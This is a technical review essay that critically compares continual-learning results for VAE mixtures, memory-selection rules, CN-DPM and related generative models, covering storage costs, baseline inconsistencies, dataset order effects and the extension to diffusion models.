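On the stream of faces and chairs, the VAE teacher's average FID was slightly worse than the reservoir memory's (16.21 against 15.93). It was a little better on the faces (20.63 against 20.82) but worse on the chairs (11.79 against 11.04). This stream changes dataset only once, so errors have little chance to compound, and a store of real images worked about as well as five VAEs and a student. The GAN and diffusion teachers had better averages than the reservoir only because they did better on the faces (18.05 and 17.14); they were slightly worse on the chairs (11.32 and 11.35). Diffusion improved the average by only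 0.44 points over GANs and took much longer to train.

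## What the split benchmarks show about memory, components and sharing

The growing teacher combines a short-term memory, frozen components and generated images, so it is hard to tell from its results how much each part contributes. Several papers by Ye and Bors from 2022 and 2023 allow closer comparisons, because they test mixtures and single VAEs with different memories on the same streams. All the models are small VAEs, and their scores date from that period.

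### Selected images against random ones

In 2022, Ye and Bors trained the same single VAE with two kinds of memory. One removed images at random once it held 3,000. The other, Online Cooperative Memorization, selects images for its long-term store by their similarity to those already there. In 2023, Ye and Bors added results for reservoir sampling and maximally interfered retrieval, also with 3,000 images. The table gives log-likelihoods.

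| Stream | Random removal | Reservoir | Interfered retrieval | Selected images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | −150.79 | −144.17 | −143.27 | −132.07 |
| Split Fashion | −280.54 | −276.60 | −274.72 | −250.74 |
| Split MNIST-Fashion | −247.46 | −240.02 | −238.68 | −215.62 |
| Cross-Domain | −239.71 | −239.42 | −237.93 | −201.31 |

The memory with selected images had the best score on all four streams. Its lead over the memory with random removal grew from 19 on Split MNIST to 38 on Cross-Domain, the most varied stream. It was also the smaller of the two. Its long-term store held 1,600 to 2,000 images at the end, and its short-term store held at most about 500 more.

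The reservoir scored only 0.3 better than random removal on Cross-Domain, so the random baseline was probably a reservoir or something close to it, which makes it a reasonable comparison. If the baseline had admitted every new image and the OMNIGLOT characters came last, they would have replaced nearly all the digits and clothing in the memory, and its score should have been far worse than the reservoir's.

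It is less clear that the selection rule caused the better results, because the memories also differ in structure. The short-term store holds every new image for a while, so the VAE trains on the whole stream. A reservoir admits fewer new images as the stream goes on. With 3,000 slots, it admits only about 12,000 of the 60,000 MNIST images. If the baseline VAE trained only on the images in its memory, it did not train on the other 48,000 or so.

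Ye and Bors do not report a test that moves random images from the short-term to the long-term store, which would separate the two effects. *Appendix for Continual Variational Autoencoder Learning via Online Cooperative Memorization* reports the nearest substitute, which keeps both stores but replaces the Gaussian kernel with a rule based on the cosine between latent vectors. With the same 1,600 long-term images, this version scored −137.92 on Split MNIST, so about two-thirds of the gain over random removal remained after the rule changed.

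Selection also lowered the FID of reconstructed photographs, from 116.26 to 98.76 on Split CIFAR10, where both memories held about 1,000 images in total, and from 145.36 to 133.23 on ImageNet. The supplement adds a stream of Split CIFAR10, Split Tiny-ImageNet and celebrity faces, with scores only for the first two datasets. Scoring only those two makes this a more direct test of forgetting, because the model can't improve its score by doing well on the faces. Selection lowered the FID on this stream from 103.55 to 89.40.

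The cleanest comparison changes only the memory rule, but it measures classification accuracy. In *Appendix for Wasserstein Expansible Variational Autoencoder* (2023), the expanding model stores the images that its frozen components reconstruct worst. Replacing this rule with reservoir sampling lowered accuracy from 96.63% to 94.12% on Split MNIST, from 54.98% to 51.02% on Split CIFAR10 and from 25.03% to 22.18% on Split CIFAR-100.

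The benefit of selection may depend on sharp boundaries between tasks. In the main classification experiments, selection raised the model's accuracy by 1.5 to 3.9 percentage points. When the experimenters blurred the boundaries by swapping random images between tasks, the gain fell to between 0.3 and 1.1 points, less than the variation between runs on each dataset.

### Components on top of a good memory

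The table compares the expanding version of Online Cooperative Memorization with CN-DPM and with a single VAE that uses the same memory method. The comparison with the single VAE tests whether adding components still helps when the memory is good. The number of components is in brackets. The first four rows give log-likelihoods, and the last two give the FID of reconstructions.

| Stream | Selected memory, one VAE | Selected memory, mixture | CN-DPM |
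|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | −132.07 | −115.89 (5) | −120.71 (30) |
| Split Fashion | −250.74 | −237.69 (10) | −257.56 (30) |
| Split MNIST-Fashion | −215.62 | −187.49 (10) | −236.79 (30) |
| Cross-Domain | −201.31 | −177.29 (11) | −218.15 (30) |
| Split CIFAR10 | 98.76 | 92.99 (3) | 95.23 (30) |
| CIFAR10, Tiny-ImageNet, faces | 89.40 | 80.25 (5) | 97.49 (20) |

Adding components improved every score. The likelihood gains of 13 to 28 are far larger than the 2.4 at most that a mixture of 11 components can gain by reporting its best component for each image. The gains are largest on the two streams that join several datasets, as one would expect if a single VAE has trouble modelling very different images at once. On photographs, FID improved by a modest 6 and 9 points.

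The number of components matters less than how the model uses them. With 30 components, CN-DPM beat the single VAE by 11 on Split MNIST, but was 7 worse on Split Fashion and 17 to 21 worse on the joined black-and-white streams. It may have done worse because each component learns from only a small part of the stream. If 30 components divided Fashion equally, each would get 2,000 images.

LIMix, an earlier mixture model by Ye and Bors, did worse still. It was designed for known task boundaries and reuses an existing component when a new task resembles an old one. For these experiments, Ye and Bors gave it a memory and up to 30 components. It scored −146.23 on Split MNIST, only 5 better than the single VAE with random removal. On Split CIFAR10 its FID was 156.46, 40 points worse than the same VAE.

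Results from 2023 suggest that careful selection of images for the memory matters less once a model freezes its components. The adversarial expansion method of Ye and Bors keeps only the newest images, so its memory is not meant to represent earlier data. It still scored −103.93 on Split MNIST with five components and −231.10 on Split Fashion with ten. The mixture with selected images scored 12 and 7 lower with the same numbers of components. On the joined streams, the adversarial method was ahead by 16 and 12. The frozen components in such a mixture retain what the model learned earlier, so the memory is needed mainly for the component that is still training.

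The Wasserstein Expansible VAE allows a direct check, because Ye and Bors tested it with and without its selection rule:

| Stream | Without selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | −99.29 (5) | −89.66 (3) |
| Split Fashion | −230.52 (10) | −225.98 (10) |
| Split MNIST-Fashion | −179.23 (10) | −172.47 (8) |
| Cross-Domain | −168.67 (11) | −161.26 (9) |

Selection improved these scores by 5 to 10, compared with 19 to 38 in the single VAE. The two experiments use different selection rules, so the gains are only roughly comparable. Selection also reduced the number of components on three of the four streams. Keeping the images that the frozen components reconstruct worst focuses the new component on what the mixture does not already model well, which may leave less for later components to learn.

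Adding components soon brings smaller gains. In a variant of the 2022 mixture, each component's encoder compares the images separately and the program averages the results. This variant grew to ten components instead of five but scored only 2.65 higher on Split MNIST, at −113.24. Ye and Bors also lowered the expansion threshold of the Wasserstein method, which created many more components but brought no significant improvement over three components. With the 2022 mixture, however, lowering the threshold to 5 improved the score considerably. The useful number of components evidently depends on how different they are.

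None of these comparisons separates the effect of freezing from the effect of size. The five-component mixture has more than three times as many parameters as the single VAE. With as many parameters as the mixture, the single VAE could have hidden layers about 525 units wide instead of 200. A wider VAE with the same memory might forget less, but Ye and Bors did not include one.

### Sharing parts between components

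All components of the Online Recursive VAE share a frozen base, and each also uses the encoders of all earlier components. In 2023, Ye and Bors compared it with a single VAE, a BatchEnsemble VAE and CN-DPM. They limited the memory to 512 images, so the scores are not comparable with those from 2022. The first four columns of results give log-likelihoods for models trained with the importance-weighted objective and 50 codes per image, the only objective for which the paper reports CN-DPM results. The last column gives results for the recursive model trained with the ordinary ELBO. The table restores some minus signs missing from the paper.

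| Stream | Single VAE | BatchEnsemble VAE | CN-DPM | Recursive VAE | Recursive VAE, ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | −211.64 | −207.27 (20) | −113.15 (29) | −133.45 (7) | −108.21 (14) |
| Split Fashion | −324.33 | −330.27 (20) | −266.22 (30) | −262.68 (13) | −281.76 (18) |
| Split MNIST-Fashion | −278.42 | −290.93 (10) | −242.54 (30) | −246.48 (15) | −241.40 (14) |
| MFO | −363.19 | −1069.29 (20) | −230.03 (30) | −246.48 (15) | −227.58 (13) |

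The recursive model was far better than the single VAE on all four streams. It did not beat CN-DPM by a large margin, although Ye and Bors write that it outperforms the other baselines by that much. With the same objective, CN-DPM was better on every stream except Split Fashion. The recursive model leads on all four only if one picks its best objective for each stream, and then its lead is between 1 and 5. Picking versions by test score also favours the method with more versions.

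The recursive model roughly matched CN-DPM with about half as many components. This is some evidence for sharing, since one aim of sharing is a compact model. But the two models also use different expansion rules, and Ye and Bors set the recursive model's threshold separately for different streams (30 for Split MNIST, 40 for Split Fashion and 500 for the other two), explicitly to limit the number of components. The component count therefore partly reflects their choice of threshold.

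The MFO row is little use for judging forgetting because its images arrive in random order. The BatchEnsemble VAE scored −1069.29 on it and a single VAE trained with the ELBO scored −1086.42, both far below the −543 that a model would score by giving every pixel a probability of 0.5. These two models must have failed to train properly or assigned very high probability to wrong pixel values. The recursive model also has the same importance-weighted score and number of components on MFO as on Split MNIST-Fashion, which looks like a copying error.

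The BatchEnsemble results show a risk of extreme sharing. Its twenty members share most of their weights and in effect behaved like one model, doing 4 better than a single VAE on Split MNIST and 6 worse on Split Fashion. The lack of task boundaries may be more of a problem than the sharing. *Appendix for Wasserstein Expansible Variational Autoencoder* includes a sequence of five datasets on which BatchEnsemble received the boundaries. Its average squared reconstruction error was 31.91, against 80.47 for the Wasserstein Expansible VAE, which did not receive them. A model that receives the boundaries can give each dataset its own member, and small differences between members are then enough to keep the datasets separate.

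On photographs, the recursive model had a clear lead in the FID of its reconstructions:

| Stream | Single VAE | BatchEnsemble VAE | CN-DPM | Recursive VAE | Recursive VAE, pretrained base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR10 | 138.37 | 146.30 | 142.36 | 122.73 | 126.76 |
| Split Tiny-ImageNet | 155.82 | 170.62 | 171.10 | 131.46 | 140.56 |

CN-DPM did worse than the single VAE on both streams, although in 2022 it had done better than a single VAE with random removal on Split CIFAR10. Having many components was therefore not enough in this experiment. The model that reused its earlier encoders did best, which is the paper's strongest result in favour of sharing.

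The architecture is another possible explanation, because the recursive model's decoder receives a code from every component. With five components, it gets five descriptions of the test image, and the KL term has such a small weight that adding detail to each one raises the loss only slightly. This alone could improve reconstructions, even if the old encoders contained no useful knowledge. Scoring images generated from the prior would be a better test. A control with several new encoders in place of the old ones would also help.

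With a pretrained base, FID was 4 points worse on Split CIFAR10 and 9 points worse on Split Tiny-ImageNet, though still 12 and 15 points better than the single VAE's. If the main benefit of sharing came from good general features, a base pretrained on other datasets should have helped, but those datasets may have been a poor match for the streams.

The two ablations, both on Split MNIST, varied the expansion threshold and the memory size. Lowering the threshold produced more components and better scores, so reusing old encoders did not remove the need for new ones. Increasing the memory from 192 to 1,024 images had no consistent benefit, and Ye and Bors recommend 256 or 320 as a compromise between performance and model size. A larger memory gives the current component more images, but it also delays expansion, because the program checks whether to add a component only when the memory is full.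 The first check comes after three batches with 192 images and after 16 with 1,024. Because memory size changes both the number of images and the timing of the checks, the ablation cannot separate their effects. In the Wasserstein paper, by contrast, all three expanding models tested improved as the memory grew from 500 to 2,500 images.

Neither paper tests the same mixture both with a shared base and with separate VAEs. According to the 2022 paper's supplement, its mixture also uses a shared base. Its good results therefore show that a mixture can share a base and still forget little, but not that sharing improves the scores.

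### Storage in bytes

The result tables list the number of stored images and the number of components in separate columns, which makes it easy to overlook how much space a component takes. For example, a VAE for MNIST might have an encoder with layers of 784, 200, 200 and 50 units, with separate outputs for the mean and the variance, and a decoder that mirrors it. The encoder would have 217,300 parameters and the decoder 207,984, or about 425,000 in total. At four bytes each, they take up 1.7 MB. An MNIST image takes 784 bytes at one byte per pixel, so this VAE needs as much space as about 2,170 images, more than most of the memories in these experiments hold.

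*Appendix for Continual Variational Autoencoder Learning via Online Cooperative Memorization* reports that the components of the mixture used in the likelihood tests share a base made up of the first layer of the encoder and the first layer of the decoder. Each component has its own remaining layers. With 50 latent dimensions, the base has 167,000 parameters and each component has 258,000. Five components and their base take 5.8 MB, compared with 8.5 MB for five separate VAEs.

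The table applies these sizes to Split MNIST. It counts both stores of the selected memory and assumes that CN-DPM consists of 30 separate VAEs of the same size.

| Model | Weights | Images | Total | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One VAE, random removal | 1.7 MB | 2.4 MB | 4.1 MB | −150.79 |
| One VAE, selected images | 1.7 MB | 1.6 MB | 3.3 MB | −132.07 |
| Mixture of 5, selected images | 5.8 MB | 1.3 MB | 7.1 MB | −115.89 |
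| CN-DPM, 30 components | 51.0 MB | 1.6 MB | 52.6 MB | −120.71 |

For a single VAE, the selected memory scored better with less storage, which strengthens the case for it. The case for components becomes weaker because the mixture takes twice as much space as the single VAE with selected images. With the mixture's 7.1 MB, the single VAE could store about 6,900 images instead of 2,100, but it is unknown whether it would then score as well as the mixture.

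The comparison with CN-DPM is more extreme. The whole MNIST training set takes 47 MB, so a single VAE and all of these images would still take less space than the 30 components. The VAE could then be trained on the images in random order, which would remove the continual learning problem.

The likelihood tests also reduce every pixel to black or white. If the program does this only once per image, it can store each pixel as a single bit. The full training set then takes 5.9 MB, almost the same as the space taken by the weights of the five-component mixture. If the program draws new black-and-white versions during training, it has to keep the grey values and loses this saving.

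For Split CIFAR10, the networks are much larger. According to the supplement, the shared encoder layers have 2,000, 1,500 and 1,000 units, and each component's encoder layers have 600, 300 and 200. The decoder has the same layers in reverse order, and the latent code has 200 dimensions. If the 200-unit encoder layer feeds separate outputs for the mean and the variance, one complete VAE has about 23 million parameters and takes 92 MB. A 32 by 32 colour image takes 3,072 bytes, so the VAE takes as much space as about 30,000 images, or 60% of the CIFAR10 training set.

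Three components with a shared base take up 190 MB, while the full training set takes up only 154 MB. The memory, with about 1,000 images, takes up 3 MB. The two extra components lowered the FID from 98.76 to 92.99 but added as much storage as 31,700 images. On this stream, it makes little sense to limit the memory to 1,000 images to save space while allowing components of this size. The limit could still make sense where rules forbid keeping the images.

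These conversions are rough because weights can often be stored at lower precision, images can be compressed, and a convolutional network would be much smaller than these fully connected ones. Longer streams can also favor components, because a component stays the same size however many images it learns from. A component that represents a million images well could be far more useful than 2,170 stored images.

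The published model sizes do not resolve the matter. *Appendix for Wasserstein Expansible Variational Autoencoder* lists 10 million parameters for the five-component mixture and 60 million for CN-DPM, which is 2 million per component in both cases. However, the stated layers give only about 425,000 parameters per component. These take up 1.7 MB, so the published figures may be megabytes mislabelled as millions of parameters. If they are parameter counts, each component needs as much space as 10,200 MNIST images, and the comparison is even less favourable to components.

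The mixture with selected images also took longer to train in the classification experiments. On Split MNIST, it took 10.2 minutes, compared with 0.9 for CN-DPM and 1.3 for the Wasserstein method. On Split CIFAR10, the times were 42.3, 18.6 and 20.0 minutes, respectively. Ye and Bors attribute the longer times to sample selection, so the extra computation partly offsets the storage that a selected memory saves.

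None of the generative tables in these papers compares methods with the same total storage in bytes. The original generative test of CN-DPM came much closer, with similar numbers of parameters and equal memories. CN-DPM beat a single VAE with a reservoir by only 6 in that test, a smaller gain from components than any in the 2022 likelihood tests. A VAE trained on all the data together for many passes scored about −98, 17 better than CN-DPM, so both methods still fell well short of ordinary training.

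The tables for the split streams in the 2022 paper and the Online Recursive VAE paper do not include scores for models trained in the ordinary way. Only the ImageNet table does, with Inception Scores for VAEs taken from earlier work. A standard VAE scored 5.46. The single VAE that learned ImageNet as a stream scored 3.15 with random removal and 3.36 with selected images, so selection closed about a tenth of the gap to the standard VAE.

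## How far the benchmark numbers can be trusted

### One baseline, two scores

Ye and Bors reported an FID of 95.23 for CN-DPM on Split CIFAR10 in 2022 and 142.36 in 2023. Both papers divide the photographs into ten parts by class, score reconstructions, multiply the KL term by 0.01 and limit CN-DPM to 30 components. The only relevant difference described in their main texts is the size of the memory. The networks, the number of training passes and the number of images used to compute each FID could also differ.

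| Split CIFAR10 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Images in memory | about 1,000 | 512 |
| Single VAE, FID | 116.26 | 138.37 |
| CN-DPM, FID | 95.23 | 142.36 |
| Single VAE, Inception Score | 3.84 | 2.86 |
| CN-DPM, Inception Score | 4.12 | 2.88 |

With a smaller memory, CN-DPM's FID rose by 47 points and the single VAE's by 22, enough to reverse their ranking. The smaller memory should have harmed the single VAE most, because that model has no frozen components to preserve the old classes.

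The limit on components may explain this. CN-DPM adds a component each time its memory fills with unfamiliar images. If every image counted as unfamiliar, CN-DPM with a memory of 512 would reach the limit of 30 components after 15,360 images, early in the fourth class. With a memory of 1,000, it would reach the limit at the end of the sixth class. The last component would then have to learn all later images.

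The likelihood scores fit this explanation. On Split MNIST, CN-DPM stopped at 29 components in 2023 and scored 8 better than in 2022. It reached the limit on Split Fashion and Split MNIST-Fashion, and scored 9 and 6 worse, respectively. However, the 2023 scores were computed with the importance-weighted objective, and the 2022 scores may not have been. Ye and Bors do not discuss the discrepancy in the main text.

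Whatever the cause, CN-DPM's FID differs between the two papers by twice the 24-point gap between the best and worst methods in the 2023 table. Comparing a score from one paper with a score from the other would therefore be a mistake.

### Misprints and importance samples

Five entries in the 2023 likelihood table are missing minus signs, but this is harmless because the log-probability of a black-and-white image cannot be positive. A more serious problem is that two of the three versions of the Online Recursive VAE have entries repeated between Split MNIST-Fashion and MFO, so one column is probably a copy of the other. Since nobody can tell which column is correct, these two versions provide no reliable comparison with CN-DPM on either stream.

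Ye and Bors also write that importance sampling cannot improve performance on a changing stream, but the table shows that training with 50 codes per image improved their single VAE by 14 to 17 on the three split streams. In 2022, the same change had improved a single VAE with selected images by 5 on Split MNIST and 3 on Split Fashion, but worsened it by 9 on Split MNIST-Fashion.

The 2022 evaluation used either 1,000 or 5,000 codes, and it probably matters little which. Let $v$ be the variance of the importance weights divided by the square of their mean. When $v$ is much smaller than the number of codes $k$, the estimate falls short of the true log-likelihood by about $v/(2k)$. With $v=100$, the shortfall is 0.05 for 1,000 codes and 0.01 for 5,000, while the leads in that table are often ten or more. The error can be much larger for images the encoder handles badly, such as those of a forgotten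 class, because a few codes then dominate the average.

### The order of the datasets

In their teacher-student paper, Ye and Bors repeated the six-dataset experiment with the datasets in two other orders. The table gives the average FID of the generated images.

| Method | MNIST first | MNIST last | MNIST fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, no protection | 194.0 | 126.3 | 213.7 |
| Reservoir memory | 154.2 | 129.2 | 170.9 |
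| Single VAE with replay | 131.3 | 134.4 | 186.7 |
| Single GAN with replay | 67.7 | 112.6 | 128.8 |
| CN-DPM | 104.8 | 71.6 | 106.7 |
| Growing teacher, VAEs | 102.6 | 75.6 | 74.9 |
| Growing teacher, VAEs, pruned | 100.0 | 61.9 | 108.0 |
| Growing teacher, GANs | 49.0 | 57.3 | 47.0 |
| Growing teacher, GANs, pruned | 43.1 | 54.5 | 33.1 |

When MNIST came last in the training order, fine-tuning had a better average than the reservoir and the single VAE with replay. This is because recent training on MNIST also helps with rotated MNIST, so fine-tuning scored well on two of the six datasets (30.5 and 28.9). Results from this order alone could make the other two methods look worse than no protection against forgetting.

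The third order may change the datasets as well as their order, because the text lists inverted MNIST among them but the results table lists rotated MNIST. The other two orders contain the same six datasets, and fine-tuning's average still differs by 68 points between them.

Fine-tuning may also have had less training. The growing teacher makes about 78 updates for each new batch when its memory of 5,000 images is full. If fine-tuning uses only the new batch, it makes only one update per batch. This would explain why fine-tuning scored 30.5 on MNIST even when MNIST came last, while every other method scored between 4 and 7.

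Pruning the VAE teacher lowered the FID from 75.6 to 61.9 when MNIST came last in the stream but raised it from 74.9 to 108.0 when MNIST came fourth. With MNIST fourth, the FID rose from 58.8 to 112.5 on MNIST and from 38.8 to 104.0 on rotated MNIST, so pruning probably removed components that had learned digits. The pruning rule compares what the components have learned, which depends on the order of the stream.

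The order of the datasets also changes the estimated effect of the generator type. With MNIST first, switching from VAEs to GANs accounts for most of the 82-point gap between the single VAE and the growing GANs. With MNIST last, the switch accounts for only 18 to 22 of 77 points, and replacing the single generator with a growing teacher accounts for 55 to 59. With MNIST fourth, the switch accounts for 28 to 58 of 140 points and the growing teacher for 82 to 112. The evidence for a growing teacher is therefore stronger than the main experiment suggests.

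Ye and Bors conclude that their method is robust to the order of the datasets. Their results support this for the GAN teacher, which beat all five baselines in the table by at least 14 points in each order. It also stayed ahead of CN-DPM when they varied the memory from 1,000 to 6,000 images. The support is much weaker for the VAE teacher, which lost to CN-DPM by 4 points when MNIST came last. Its pruned version lost by 1 point when MNIST came fourth. They also tested only three of the 720 possible orders.

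Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*, found a similar effect in a much simpler system. They trained a small network to imitate another network whose weights moved gradually along a fixed path, then measured the small network's error at every point on the path. The pattern of errors reversed when they reversed the path, and when they shuffled the order of the points, the error no longer depended on a point's position.

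### What a good reconstruction proves

The order experiments score generated images, but the FIDs on Split CIFAR10 and Split Tiny-ImageNet are computed on reconstructions. A model can reconstruct images well without being able to generate them. In the extreme case, an autoencoder whose code is as large as the image can copy its input. Its reconstruction FID would be zero on every class, including classes it had never seen, but random codes would decode to noise.

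Real VAEs compress their input, so they cannot copy it exactly, but they too can handle classes they have not learned. In *On robustness of generative representations against catastrophic forgetting*, Masarczyk, Deja and Trzcinski (2021) trained a classifier, an autoencoder and a VAE on only the first two classes of a dataset. They then froze each network and tested whether a linear classifier could use its internal features to tell apart the two classes in each of the dataset's five parts. The table gives average accuracy.

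| Network trained on two classes | MNIST | Fashion | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 76.8% | 74.3% | 69.2% |
| Autoencoder | 96.8% | 92.1% | 80.5% |
| VAE | 88.9% | 94.2% | 78.9% |

Masarczyk and colleagues also trained the networks on all five parts in sequence without any protection against forgetting. The linear classifiers for earlier parts soon fell to chance accuracy when they used the classifier network's features. With features from the autoencoder or the VAE, their accuracy stayed almost stable on MNIST and Fashion, averaging over 90%. Masarczyk and colleagues therefore question whether these benchmarks are still hard enough to test new methods.

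That conclusion is too broad for generative models. Each linear classifier only had to separate two classes, and the experiment measured how useful the features were, not the quality of images. The VAE trained on two digits gave only 58.6% accuracy when all ten MNIST digits had to be separated at once. But the results show that an encoder can preserve much information about images unlike those it was trained on. A model may therefore reconstruct an old class well because it can encode images in general, even if it has retained little about that class.

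Experimenters could check whether reconstruction scores reflect memory by leaving one class out of the stream and reconstructing its test images at the end. If the old classes scored no better than the missing one, their scores would not be evidence that the model remembered them. Reconstruction scores still have some use, since they improved with a better memory in the 2022 experiments.

Testing whether the decoder still produces old classes requires evaluating generated images, preferably with more than one measure. *Multiband VAE* (2021) reports precision and recall as well as FID. Precision is roughly the share of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the share of real images that resemble something the model generates. A model that still generated perfect 1s but no other digits would have high precision and low recall.

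### When the loss occurs

A final average also does not show when a model forgot a class. In *Efficient Feature Transformations for Discriminative and Generative Continual Learning* (2021), a fine-tuned GAN had a very low FID on each dataset just after training on it, but a much worse one as soon as the next dataset arrived.

Lao, Mortazavi and colleagues (2020), in *FoCL*, proposed a score that tracks the loss over time. Let $d_t^{(i)}$ be the distance, such as FID, between real images of class $i$ and the model's images of that class after it has trained on class $t$. The forgetfulness score at that point is

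$$\mathrm{FS}_t=\frac{1}{t-1}\sum_{i=1}^{t-1}\big(d_t^{(i)}-d_i^{(i)}\big).$$

This measure compares the model's current score on each old class with its score just after learning that class. At the end of the stream, it equals the measure of Wang and colleagues, but calculating it after every class also shows when the forgetting happened.

Suppose a stream has three classes, and a class has an FID of 20 when the model knows it and 80 when it does not:

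| | Loses class 1 during class 2 | Loses class 1 during class 3 | Never learns class 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final average FID | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Forgetfulness after class 2 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Forgetfulness after class 3 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Compensated score after class 2 | 80 | 20 | 80 |

The final average is the same for all three models. The forgetfulness score distinguishes the early loss from the late one, but it gives a perfect result to the model that never learned class 2, because that model had no performance on the class to lose. Lao and colleagues therefore also define a compensated score, which adds the FID of the newest class, $d_t^{(t)}$. This score still does not detect a failure to learn the first class, because it starts at the second. Publishing the FID of every class over time is safer.

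In Lao and colleagues' formulation, the model receives a class label and generates images of that class. A VAE trained on an unlabelled stream cannot generate a chosen digit, but experimenters can track the log-likelihood of each digit's test images. They can also sort the generated images with a classifier trained on the whole labelled dataset, then count the images of each digit and calculate an FID for each. The counts would show directly whether a digit had disappeared. The FIDs would be less reliable because MNIST has only about 1,000 test images per digit, fewer than the 2,048 dimensions of Inception's features.

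It is practical to score generative models after every class and compare them with upper limits on performance. *Generative Models from the perspective of Continual Learning* (2018) did this for six generative models on streams of ten classes. Its upper limits were a model trained on all past data together and a set of separate generators, one for each class.

### Whether the streams are task-free

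Training on Split MNIST is task-free in the usual sense, but the stream consists of ten distinct tasks. At most points in the stream, the most recent 512 images all show the same digit.

The blocks are also nearly equal in length, so a program could do well without detecting any change in the data. If it added a component every 3,000 images, it would finish with 20 components, most of them trained almost entirely on one digit. A mixture's success on this stream is therefore weak evidence that its expansion criterion works.

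Korte and colleagues point out that methods that find boundaries automatically still need a criterion from the experimenter, and that different criteria find different boundaries in the same stream. When experimenters tune a method's threshold to each stream, as Lee and colleagues did for CN-DPM and Ye and Bors did for the Online Recursive VAE, they give the method further information about that stream. The threshold can reflect how large the stream's changes are and how many components suit it, though not when a boundary will come. A system learning from a new stream would have to choose its threshold before seeing the data.

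A fairer test would set the threshold on one stream and keep it for the others. The growing teacher might do well on such a test, since its results were not very sensitive to its FID threshold, but Ye and Bors varied that threshold only on the six-dataset stream.

Korte and colleagues note that measures of forgetting need the stream to be divided into tasks even when training does not. Suppose a model learns the 0s, then loses them while learning the 1s. Testing after each digit shows that the model forgot the 0s, but if the first test comes after both digits, the same loss looks like a failure to learn them.

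In *Temporal Taskification in Streaming Continual Learning*, Filat, Hussain and colleagues (2026) measured how much results depend on the way a stream is divided. They split 40 weeks of network traffic into windows of 9, 30 or 44 days, keeping the data, forecasting model and training budget fixed. Replaying stored examples seemed to cause more forgetting than plain fine-tuning with 9-day windows (0.20 against 0.08, in scaled squared error), but much less with 44-day windows (2.15 against 5.71).

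The experiment has some weaknesses. Filat and colleagues scale the target by its largest value in each window, so the division into windows also affects the units of error. Their results table does not show variation between repeated runs. The experiment also uses forecasts of network traffic, which give little evidence of the effect's size for images. Still, the reversal is a good reason to publish the division along with any forgetting score.

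Korte and colleagues reviewed 14 benchmarks and classified Split MNIST as a sequence of blocks with abrupt changes. Some of the others, such as CLEAR and CLOC, use photographs in the order people took them, but none of the VAE experiments discussed here uses such a stream. CURL and CN-DPM both performed well on digits that changed gradually, without sharp boundaries, which partly addresses this gap.

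### Variation between runs and replication

The generative tables of 2022, 2023 and 2025 give one number per method and stream, with no variation between runs. Ye and Bors do give this variation for classification, where it makes some of their leads look doubtful. In 2022, Ye and Bors reported these accuracies over five runs, in per cent:

| Method | Split MNIST | Split CIFAR10 | Split CIFAR-100 |
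|---|---|---|---|
| CoPE | 93.94 ± 0.20 | 48.92 ± 1.32 | 21.62 ± 0.69 |
| Mixture with selected images | 94.02 ± 0.23 | 49.16 ± 1.52 | 21.79 ± 0.68 |

The paper says its method outperforms the state of the art, but every lead is well within the variation between runs. The growing teacher's later scores of 95.78%, 53.98% and 26.92% are clearly better than CoPE's.

The single VAE's likelihood score was up to 7 better with the reservoir of 2023 than with the random memory of 2022. If the two procedures are equivalent, this difference gives a rough estimate of how much scores can vary between runs or implementations. Such variation could explain the recursive model's leads of 1 to 5 over CN-DPM, but not the gains of 19 to 38 from selecting images.

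Agreement between papers can also be misleading. All three papers by Ye and Bors report the same classification accuracy figures for CN-DPM, down to the second decimal. The figures come from the CoPE paper and match those that Lee and colleagues first published in 2020, so repeating them adds no new evidence.

CN-DPM's log-likelihood on Split MNIST comes closest to having been independently checked. Lee and colleagues' result is equivalent to about −115, and Ye and Bors obtained −120.71 and −113.15 with their versions. The agreement is encouraging, although the two groups divided the digits differently and used different numbers of components.

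No other group appears to have published a replication of the generative results for Online Cooperative Memorization, the Online Recursive VAE or the growing teacher. Ye and Bors have released code for the first two, so other researchers could repeat those experiments with several random seeds and class orders.

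## Whether the remedies carry over to diffusion and flow models

Most of the VAE experiments date from 2022 and 2023. Many image generators are now diffusion or flow models, which turn noise into an image in many small steps. To train a diffusion model, a program mixes a real image $x_0$ with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\alpha_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise level $t$ rises, and the network learns to predict $\epsilon$ from $x_t$. Generation starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, often over hundreds of steps. A flow model learns a velocity instead, which gives the direction and speed at which a partly formed image should change, and a numerical solver follows this velocity from noise to image. A VAE's decoder needs only one pass, so replaying generated images is far more expensive with these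 models. Taking fewer steps saves time, but it makes the images blurrier, and the next model then learns from the blurry images.

### Mixtures and memories on unlabelled streams

*Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Learning for Lifelong Generative Modelling* (Ye, Bors and Zhang, 2025) introduced the Dynamic Expansion Diffusion Model, a growing mixture of diffusion models for streams without task labels. Only the newest model trains, on a memory of up to 2,000 recent images, and the older ones stay frozen. Like the growing teacher's diffusion components, each component also keeps a very small set of real images to represent what it has learned.

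Once the main memory is full, the program compares each new batch with these small sets. It adds noise to the images and measures their Jensen–Shannon divergence, as in one version of the Dynamic Cluster Memory, then averages the result over pairs of new and stored images. If the average reaches a threshold $\gamma$ for every component, the program freezes the current model, starts another and empties the memory. Unlike the growing teacher's FID test, the comparison includes the component that is still training, so further images of the current class are less likely to trigger an expansion.

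The exact Jensen–Shannon divergence cannot exceed $\log 2\approx0.69$, but $\gamma$ ranges from 0 to 40. The program must therefore use another quantity, perhaps a Gaussian approximation or a sum over pixels. Either would grow with the pixel distance between two images. Averaging over pairs then also includes the variety within each set, as the growing teacher's pruning rule does, so a varied class could score as new when compared with the component that is learning it.

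When the stream ends, the program prunes components that resemble one another. To generate an image, it picks one of the remaining components with equal probability, regardless of how many classes each has learned.

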